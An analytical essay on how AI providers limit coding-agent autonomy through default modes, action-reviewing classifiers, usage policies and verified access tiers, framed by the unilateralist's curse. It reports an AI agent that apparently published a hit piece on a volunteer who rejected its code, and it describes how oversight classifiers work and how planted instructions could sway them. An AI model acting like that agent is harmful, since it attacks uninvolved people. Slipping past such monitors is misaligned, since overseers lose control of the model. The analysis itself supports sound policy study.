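# How AI Providers' Limits on Agent Autonomy Shift Decisions from Users to Firms

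## The unilateralist's curse and the choice to let an AI agent act alone

AI agents are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. A person can approve each action or leave the agent to work alone. Providers, the companies that run the models and sell access to them, influence this choice by choosing the setting in which an agent starts, forbidding some uses in their policies, and asking some customers to prove who they are before granting them more access. Each of these limits shifts part of a decision from the people who use agents to the firms that supply them. One argument for this shift comes from philosophical work on what goes wrong when any one of many people can do something that affects everybody.

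### One coding agent, two degrees of autonomy

With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the step from one arrangement to the other is small. A developer types a request, such as repairing a failing test, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands until the test passes. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the software stops before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt asking a person to approve the action. Manual mode was the default until August 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described this default as "purposefully conservative".

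If the developer wants a much larger job done by morning, one option is auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) reviews the agent's actions in the developer's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of Nuro, a self-driving company whose research agents work overnight and return finished code changes for people to review in the morning. Another option is bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts or classifier review, apart from a few stops, such as one on commands that would delete the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated environments, where the agent cannot damage the user's own machine. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for the agent's unchecked actions.

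The AI model and its tools are the same at midnight as they were at noon. Only the model's autonomy has changed, meaning how far it may act without a person approving or supervising each step. The developer who granted that autonomy is the delegator, and Anthropic is the provider. An organisation that makes the same choice for its staff is also a delegator.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy in nearly the same way and treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They rank agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The developer in the example goes from roughly an approver to roughly an observer. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent can access. An agent that can only use a calculator can run all day unsupervised and do little harm, while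 one that can publish to the web could do more harm in ten minutes. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) also places autonomy on a spectrum, so "letting the agent act alone" is shorthand for a move along that spectrum.

### The model

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) start from the winner's curse, a known problem with auctions. When many bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the winner is usually the one who overestimated most, and therefore overpays. Bostrom and colleagues found the same structure in decisions about the common good. They call the people who decide "agents", but "deciders" avoids confusion with AI agents.

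In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each of N deciders can carry out an act. Its true value to everyone combined is V*, which none of them knows. Each decider's estimate of that value is V* plus their own error d. The errors are independent and have cumulative distribution function F, so F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each decider acts if their own estimate is above zero.

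Take an act that does harm on balance, so that V* is negative. A given decider mistakes it for a good one when their error is larger than −V*, which happens with probability

p = 1 − F(−V*).

The act stays undone only if all N deciders judge it correctly, and the chance of that is (1 − p)^N. The probability that somebody goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

Let V* = −1, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Then F(1) is about 0.84 and p is about 0.16, so a person deciding alone misjudges the act roughly one time in six. The chance P that at least one person acts is about 0.50 with four deciders, 0.58 with five, and 0.97 with twenty. A worse act takes more deciders to become likely, but the number can still be realistic. At V* = −3, only about one person in 740 would misjudge the act, yet if a thousand people can do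 it, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.74.

As N grows, P approaches 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013, the earlier working-paper version) gives a short proof: if F(−V*) is less than 1, multiplying it by itself enough times brings it as close to zero as one likes. But if there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be, and the act is too bad for even an error that large to make it look good, P is zero for any N. Whether such a limit exists is a factual question about the people concerned, and among millions of users a single exception would break it.

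Good acts rarely go undone. When V* = +1 and five people can act, no one acts only if all five mistakenly decide against it, and the chance of that is about one in ten thousand.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If all the deciders shared the same error, P would stay at 0.16 however many of them there were. People who delegate to AI agents read the same news and use the same few products, so their errors must overlap to some degree, and the number of users overstates the N that belongs in the formula. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that real deciders have partly shared information and different starting beliefs, and that allowing for this makes the model much more complicated.

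### Good intentions, and the power to block

Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. The average of many people's estimates tends to be close to the truth, which is the idea behind Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem about majority votes. But when any one person can act alone, whether the group acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to exceed the truth by more as the group grows. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 above the truth, and the highest of a hundred is about 2.5 above it.

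Bostrom and colleagues' clearest historical case is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people there could have done in the nineteenth century. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported about two dozen for hunting, reportedly expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

Self-interest is a separate source of error that adds to this one. A delegator who can sleep while an unsupervised agent works may let it run even when they suspect that the harm to others outweighs their own benefit. They may also overestimate that benefit. The model leaves out both effects, so in this respect its figures for ordinary commercial users are more likely to be too low than too high.

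The curse also works in reverse when an act needs everyone's cooperation, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead if every object in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused. Similarly, each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council holds a veto. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If five people must all consent to an act worth +1, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 0.58. Requiring more approvals for an AI agent's actions therefore has a drawback. If a company requires sign-off from five separate reviewers, one of them will often block a useful action by mistake.

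### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act, or to block action, on their own judgement, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

One way to reduce the unilateralist's curse is for the deciders to share their evidence and reasoning, which should make their estimates converge. This works for a committee, but it works poorly when the deciders cannot identify one another, when talking is slow, or when the information is itself dangerous, such as a method for making a virus more transmissible. Even fully informed people still disagree. The many thousands of developers who leave coding agents running on a given night have no practical way to confer.

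A decider can instead correct for the curse without consulting the others, much as a sensible bidder in an auction bids less than their own estimate. A decision to act changes the outcome only if everyone else has declined, so each decider should ask what the act is probably worth if they are the person who likes it most. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this implies when V* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Two deciders should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four only on an estimate above 1. Each decider needs to know roughly how many others there are and to trust them to apply the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out the calculation, and someone deciding whether to switch off an agent's permission prompts is unlikely to try.

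The remaining approach lets people keep their beliefs but limits who may act on them. Bostrom and colleagues sum it up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Their starkest example is a rule that the tallest person able to carry out the act decides for everyone. That person goes ahead if they judge the act to be good, and everyone else holds back, whatever they think. Height is a deliberately arbitrary criterion, unrelated to judgement, but the rule still removes the curse because the outcome depends on one ordinary estimate instead of the highest of many.

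The following figures are for five deciders, under the same assumptions as the worked example. The second row uses a threshold of 1, which is the best value for four people but slightly too low for five.

| Rule | Chance that an act worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that an act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 11% | 97% |
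| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All pool their estimates and act on the average | 1% | 99% |

The tallest-decides rule cuts the chance of the harmful act from 58% to 16%. That 16% is p, the error rate of one person deciding alone, which the rule cannot lower. The rule also blocks the good act about one time in six, which almost never happens when everyone is free to act. These figures hold only if the tallest person is unbiased. If they overrate acts of this kind by one unit, they will approve the harmful act half the time, which is as bad as having four unbiased people each act on their own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues say that the rule gives no protection against errors or biases in its one decider, and that people are unlikely to accept it.

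They prefer forms of deference that people already accept. Deciders can follow existing laws and customs that restrain acting alone, though national laws only shift the problem from individual deciders to countries if one permissive country is enough for the action to go ahead. Deciders can also agree on a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled guidelines. They can hold a majority vote, which does well in the table because it uses the middle estimate and ignores the extremes. If they can't vote, each can consider how a vote would have gone.

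Holding a vote requires deciding who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues mostly imagine a vote among those able to carry out the act, partly because that group is easy to identify, but they acknowledge that two of three such people might favour something that millions of affected people oppose. In the working paper, they also worry that a norm of conformity helps groups that are already powerful to act together, such as a cartel of mafia bosses that the public would rather see fall apart. Both points apply to AI. An agent's users and its provider are the ones able to launch it, and the people it might harm may be neither.

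### When the harm falls on someone else

The model concerns acts that significantly affect people other than the one who decides. The curse does not arise when a bad choice harms only the person who makes it. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's allegation that Claude Code had destroyed the developer's own work. If the allegation is true, the loss was serious, but it fell on the person who had let the agent run commands. The loss did not depend on how many other people were running agents that day, and closer supervision by the developer might have prevented it.

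A case from February 2026 fits the model much better. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. A long article attacking him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's explanation that the agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. According to the operator, it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data safe. When the agent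 reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

How far the agent acted alone remains uncertain. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that it wrote and published the article without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The operator is anonymous, and the only public logs of the agent's activity are from the code-hosting site GitHub. On the most likely reading, the case has the features that Bostrom and colleagues describe. The operator meant to do something useful but misjudged the risk, and this harmed a person who had no say. Other operators' caution did not protect Shambaugh, and neither did the isolated machine, because that kind of isolation protects the delegator's files but leaves the agent free to publish.

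Two of the model's assumptions don't fit AI agents well. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the act has the same value whoever carries it out. But letting an agent run overnight is riskier for a hobbyist who hasn't tested it and doesn't review its output than for a team that does both, so some of the variation among delegators reflects real differences in risk rather than error. The model also assumes that once one person has acted, further people acting adds nothing. This is true of releasing a secret or a self-spreading program, and only in such cases does the least cautious user set the outcome for everyone. When a thousand agents each leave a small mess in someone else's project, the damage grows with the number of careless delegators. With p at 0.16, about 160 of a thousand deciders would misjudge the act, and each would add to the damage.

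Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Society often has later checks that catch a lone enthusiast's mistake. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because years of trials will follow. An agent working overnight has some of that protection if a human reviews its code in the morning, but not if it publishes as it goes. Armstrong thinks the curse is most dangerous with rare but extreme harms, weak regulation and new technologies, and he named future AI as a case that combined all three.

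Bostrom and colleagues' paper does not mention AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies their term to AI developers, but to a different problem, in which developers race because they distrust a rival's safeguards. Treating a provider as the tallest person, whose one decision replaces those of its customers, extends the original argument, and the comparison is imperfect while several providers decide separately. Armstrong's reply is closer to the subject and less favourable to the firms. He observed that a large technology company can roll out an innovation to many people at once, perhaps before any regulator can respond, and so should not rely on its own first judgement of the benefits. On that view, a provider that loosens a default for all its users may itself be the unilateralist.

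## The controls providers use: defaults, policies and verified access

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, but users could switch it off with a keystroke. By contrast, customers who want to use Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity capabilities have to apply, prove who they are and wait for a decision.

A default applies unless the user changes it, while a cap can be lifted only with the provider's consent. This difference matters for the unilateralist's curse because, in Bostrom and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on whoever is keenest to act. A cautious default probably reduces the number of people who let agents run unchecked, since some people leave their settings alone, but the keenest person can change it. A cap stops that person unless they find another supplier.

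Company administrators can lock settings for their staff. This moves the decision from the employee to the company, which is itself a delegator, rather than to the provider. The lock still looks like a cap to the employee.

The table lists the main controls from loosest to firmest. The order is approximate. A usage policy, for example, has strict terms but does little to stop someone who ignores them.

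| Control | What a user can do | What an administrator can do | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | Switch to another mode | Choose the starting mode, or remove some modes | The starting mode for everyone else |
| Automatic review of actions | Edit the rules or leave the mode | Add rules that staff cannot delete | The built-in rules |
| Usage policy | Comply or risk losing access | Add stricter house rules | The terms |
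| Spending limit | Buy more usage on some plans | Set budgets for teams | Allowances and prices |
| Identity check | Apply | Apply for the organisation and choose who gets access | Who passes |
| Withdrawal of access | Fix the problem and reapply | Remove access from staff | Whether to restore access |

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on its Team plan. Developers had to switch it on, and administrators could disable it. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended it to customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, and they also had to opt in.

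On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change with tests in which the classifier caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Auto mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers, the cloud platforms and the API (the interface developers use to call a model from their own software) to give administrators time to review it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which extended the change well beyond programming.

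Anthropic has since removed most of the remaining exemptions in Claude Code. From version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan and every cloud provider. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do sessions on older models that don't support auto mode. Anthropic also tightened the default for some automated scripts, which run with nobody at the keyboard. These could previously start in auto mode, but since version 2.1.302 they start in Manual mode, and Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for approval in advance.

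People who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, although many of them see a one-time offer to switch in Claude Code. The interface also steers users in smaller ways. When Claude Code prompts a developer in Manual mode to approve a shell command, one option both approves the command and switches to auto mode.

### One command in auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and tidy up the branch, the copy of the project they are working on. The agent fixes the test and then attempts a force push, a command that overwrites the shared version of the branch with the agent's version. If a colleague has added work to the shared version in the meantime, the command could erase it.

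Claude Code first compares the command with the developer's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks a matching command in every mode, an "ask" rule produces a permission prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets the command run without further review. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. It still applies narrow ones, such as a rule that permits running the project's tests.

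If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. A force push is neither, so the classifier evaluates it.

The classifier receives the developer's messages, the agent's earlier actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's written instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the explanations could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that the results could include instructions planted in a web page or file. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer, and only the commands it flags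 go to a slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding.

Inside the classifier, Anthropic ranks the rules in four levels:

- "Hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user has said.
- "Soft deny" rules block destructive actions that a user might legitimately want.
- "Allow" rules make exceptions to the soft denials.
- A specific request from the user overrides any soft denial that remains.

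Force pushes are on the built-in soft-deny list. The developer asked the agent to tidy up the branch, which is too vague to count as permission, so the classifier blocks the force push. If the developer had written "force-push this branch", the classifier would have allowed it.

The agent then receives the reason for the block, usually just the name of the rule, with an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the refusal. It might push its changes to a new branch instead. The developer can also approve a retry from a list of blocked actions, or name the action in a new message. That permission covers one force push, and the classifier will block the next unless the developer has made clear that the permission is ongoing.

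If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Users can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes once the developer approves the action in the prompt. An unattended script usually has no prompt to fall back on. In Anthropic's original design, such a run ended when it reached either limit. Now the agent skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

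Anthropic has also begun to move the review from the user's computer to its own servers. When the server reviews an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. Users can switch back, so server review is another default. But Anthropic can turn off auto mode remotely, and affected sessions then start in Manual mode.

### What "never" means in auto mode

The built-in hard-deny rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private material outside the user's trusted systems. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve this, even at the user's request. A developer who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

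Users can remove the exfiltration rule. If they write their own hard-deny list and leave out a short term that keeps Anthropic's defaults, their list replaces the built-in one, which contains the rule. The same applies to the soft-deny list, which covers force pushes, changes to live services and code that the agent downloads and runs immediately. Anthropic advises users to drop the defaults only if they intend to take full responsibility for the list, but they don't need its permission.

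Administrators have more power over staff, but not all of their rules are binding. An employee can't delete an entry that the company has added to the classifier's rules, but an employee's own allow rule can override the company's soft denials. To set a limit that staff cannot override, an administrator needs a separate deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier checks the command.

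Pressing Shift+Tab once switches a session from auto mode to Manual mode. Bypass mode takes more effort to use, because the developer has to enable it when launching the program. A project's settings file can't switch on either auto mode or bypass mode, so opening a downloaded project can't loosen a developer's settings without the developer's knowledge. The classifier also blocks the agent from starting a second agent that runs without approval or isolation. Administrators can remove auto mode and bypass mode for their staff.

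Since version 2.1.311 of Claude Code, users can set the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS to turn off the prompt that bypass mode shows before commands that would delete their home directory. The name may discourage some people, but users still decide whether to set it.

### Codex: review at the edge of a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Inside the sandbox, it usually acts without asking. To go further, for example by editing a file elsewhere on the computer, it has to request approval. OpenAI sends those requests to the user by default. Full-access mode, the nearest equivalent of Claude Code's bypass mode, removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

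Until April 2026, users of OpenAI's agents had to choose between frequent interruptions and full access with little oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that OpenAI added auto-review to give them a third option. Under auto-review, a separate agent answers the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

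Auto-review therefore covers less than Claude Code's auto mode. It doesn't check commands that can run inside the sandbox, whereas Claude Code's classifier checks most shell commands unless a user's rule has already settled them. Unreviewed commands can do little harm if the sandbox contains nothing valuable and has no network connection, but they can do a lot if the user has given the sandbox access to much of the computer.

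The two reviewers also use different evidence. OpenAI's can read the results of earlier actions and occasionally looks things up, so it has more context than Anthropic's classifier. It is also more exposed to planted instructions, the risk that led Anthropic to withhold action results from its classifier. Neither reviewer sees the main agent's private reasoning.

Codex stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. Claude Code returns to permission prompts at the equivalent point. A Codex user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again.

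Customers can change much of this, as they can with Claude Code. OpenAI publishes the reviewer's default policy, and individual users can substitute their own, although a company's policy takes precedence. Administrators can also block full access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives the company's configuration for its own staff, which permits only the sandboxed modes.

### Usage policies and spending limits

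A usage policy is a contract term that applies in every mode. It doesn't block an action in advance unless the provider builds a filter to enforce it. Without a filter, the provider has to notice the breach and then restrict the customer.

The general policies of the three largest American providers require human review for certain decisions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit, medicine and law without human review. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously damage a person's rights. Anthropic's Usage Policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review Claude's output to consumers on matters such as law, health care, insurance or finance.

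All of these human-review clauses apply only to decisions about certain subjects. A bank that lets an agent reject loan applications on its own would break them, but a hobbyist who leaves an agent to submit code to strangers' projects all night would not. General bans on harassment or hacking could still apply to what the hobbyist's agent does, but they would apply equally if a person had approved every step.

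Spending limits restrict agents more mechanically, because a long-running agent consumes paid usage at every step. A budget therefore limits how long it can work, even in bypass mode. Administrators set some of these limits. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) introduced a single shared budget for each team. Providers also set limits themselves. The first October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* let customers on the Max plan spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5.1 and Fable, after which they could switch to another model or buy more usage.

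Customers can buy a larger allowance, so it works mostly as a price. It is also a poor measure of danger, since the article attacking Scott Shambaugh would have used a tiny fraction of the computing that an overnight software job needs.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

Identity checks are a much firmer control. They are still rare for most customers, though Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reported that from July 2026 Anthropic could ask people on its Free, Pro and Max plans for identity documents and biometric data. The revised policy did not specify when Anthropic would ask, and it exempted business subscriptions.

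The more developed schemes concern cybersecurity, where the same skill can serve a defender or an attacker. They use tiered access, in which a provider gives stronger capabilities or looser safeguards only to users who pass further checks. Under OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, ordinary customers get general-purpose models with standard safeguards. OpenAI offers two further tiers to those it approves: Daybreak Blue for defensive work, such as analysing malware or testing a patch, and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on systems that the customer owns or has permission to test. The table shows the position in late 2026.

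| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
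| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

A few Red customers also keep access to an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI will remove from its API in February 2027. Blue customers can use OpenAI's newest general-purpose models, but with the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI says it is working to let them use Astra with fewer refusals too.

An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables password sign-in, and register at least one physical security key, a small device used to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. They can begin the identity check only after meeting these requirements, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI set 1 September 2026 as the date for the security-key rule, then gave existing users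 until 1 October. Organisations follow a separate process.

Approved customers still have to switch on their Daybreak access. In an organisation, an owner has to enable it for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to turn it on before making a request. Daybreak therefore combines a cap with a default, because OpenAI decides who may have the looser safeguards and they stay off until the approved customer chooses to use them.

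OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports August tests of how often the company's models would carry out advanced requests at different access tiers. Such requests included developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

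The gap between standard and Blue access was tiny because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused this kind of work, even though Blue removed the filters that screen requests before they reach the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. In one example, when a user asked for a tool to get past the password protection on a Mac and read Chrome's stored cookies, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it.

These percentages measure compliance more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits on one benchmark, but worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing reports on them. On a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best. So moving from Blue to Red access mainly removes refusals, and a Blue customer already has most of the ability. The figures also come from OpenAI's own test of models, and it has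 since added newer models alongside them.

### One Anthropic model under two names

Anthropic sells the same model under different names, with different safeguards for each. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both use the same underlying model.

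The difference was a set of classifiers around Fable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, these screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would flag harmless requests. They diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

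The same arrangement applies to the current versions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model, and the benchmark results show where the safeguards intervene. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents, but Anthropic gives only the Mythos score for cybersecurity and protein design.

Customers get access to Mythos through two verification programmes, one for life scientists and one for security teams. The security programme has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions for each. The tiers also loosen the safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models.

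Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and covers up to 75 people per organisation. The applicant must show that it does this work, for example with an industry accreditation, and confirm that it carries out background checks and controls its staff's devices. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and covers up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the scheme through which it first shared Mythos, move into this tier.

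Anthropic may reject even an honest applicant after considering where the organisation operates, whether a government could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Approved customers must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

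### Withdrawal of access

Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its cybersecurity programme at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If an organisation exceeds the number of people allowed in its Red Team or Specialized tier through Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces there automatically lose access until it is back within the limit.

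At OpenAI, an individual can lose Daybreak approval by turning off Advanced Account Security or no longer having a qualifying key. They must then correct the problem and verify their identity again. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision. The company has also mistakenly withdrawn Blue access from some accounts after a technical fault in its verification process. The affected customers could not correct the error themselves. OpenAI apologised and invited some of them to reapply, without promising to approve them.

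Both companies generally leave the rest of a customer's account intact when they refuse or withdraw verified access. Someone who loses access to Daybreak keeps their ChatGPT account, and an organisation that Anthropic turns down can still use the publicly available models. Neither gets the looser safeguards, but both can still leave an agent running all night.

### Verification limits capability more than autonomy

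The identity checks depend on what a customer wants a model to help with, and seldom on how closely anyone will supervise it. For example, Anthropic said in its June release that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could both work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model. It gave that ability to every Fable customer but restricted help with cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI took much the same approach with its most permissive model. In August it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk of misuse and of misbehaviour by the model itself. Yet it only "strongly" encouraged Daybreak customers to move from full-access mode to auto-review, by changing the app's defaults and design. An approved organisation could therefore run the most permissive model in full-access mode, which had the least supervision. OpenAI's advice to use isolated environments and monitor the agent's actions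 was sensible but not binding.

The Matplotlib case falls outside these checks because neither fixing bugs in scientific software nor writing an article about a volunteer would have required Daybreak Red or Mythos.

Providers set a few real caps on autonomy, mostly in products built for one purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5 to search a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. A person must review and approve every patch before anyone can apply it. Customers also can't give Mythos 5 other instructions through the product, so they can't turn the search for vulnerabilities into an attack.

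Auto mode has a similar safeguard for ordinary code. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from merging a change into the main project if no human has approved it. But this is a soft denial, so a developer can override it by telling the agent to merge that particular change, or remove it by deleting the rule.

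## Three views on who should set an agent's limits

Anthropic's rule against merging unreviewed code leaves the final decision to the software developer. People who write about AI policy disagree about who should make such decisions. Some would give them to the provider, which can see what many customers are doing and can stop any one of them. Others would leave them to the person or organisation that uses the agent and has to answer for the results. A third group thinks model-level limits are a poor safeguard and would put more effort into the email filters, software patches and laboratory checks that can keep an AI system's output from causing harm.

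Most of these writers discuss access to powerful models or criminals who misuse them, and few discuss permission prompts. So their arguments need some adapting before they apply to a well-meaning developer who leaves an agent running overnight.

### Providers should decide

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, supplied the basic argument for this view. At the time, AI developers mostly debated which research results to publish. Shevlane thought they were overlooking another option, which was to let people use a model in limited ways without giving them a copy of it.

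A developer who can only choose what to publish about a model cannot enable good uses without also enabling bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. The developer also can't take back what it publishes, and recipients can pass it on.

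Under structured access, developers let people interact with a system under controlled conditions instead of publishing it. This requires "use controls", which govern who may use the system and for what purpose. Some are built into the model, while others are procedures. A developer who doesn't want a language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. The developer also needs to stop users from getting round these controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

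All this is much easier when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can watch how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It generally allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and reviewed case by case sensitive uses such as writing social media posts.

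The argument fits the unilateralist's curse well, because once a developer has published a model, anyone who downloads it can misjudge a use and go ahead. A provider that hosts the model can stop an over-optimistic user without persuading them first. It can also notice a mistake that recurs across a thousand accounts, when each user has seen it only once and thinks it was bad luck.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity. OpenAI argues that risk depends on the model, who is using it, the evidence that they can be trusted, and how much access they have. A request to search a compiled program for weaknesses may look the same whether it comes from a hospital's security team or from someone planning to attack the hospital. OpenAI therefore offered vetted customers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer requests. The company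 warned that it might restrict access where it could see little of how the model was being used, for example when a customer came through another company's platform or had an agreement that OpenAI would keep no data.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals, while Anthropic was then sharing Mythos Preview with about 40 organisations. OpenAI said it didn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria that it would automate over time. That should make its decisions more consistent, but OpenAI still decides who gets access because it writes the criteria, even if no employee reviews the application.

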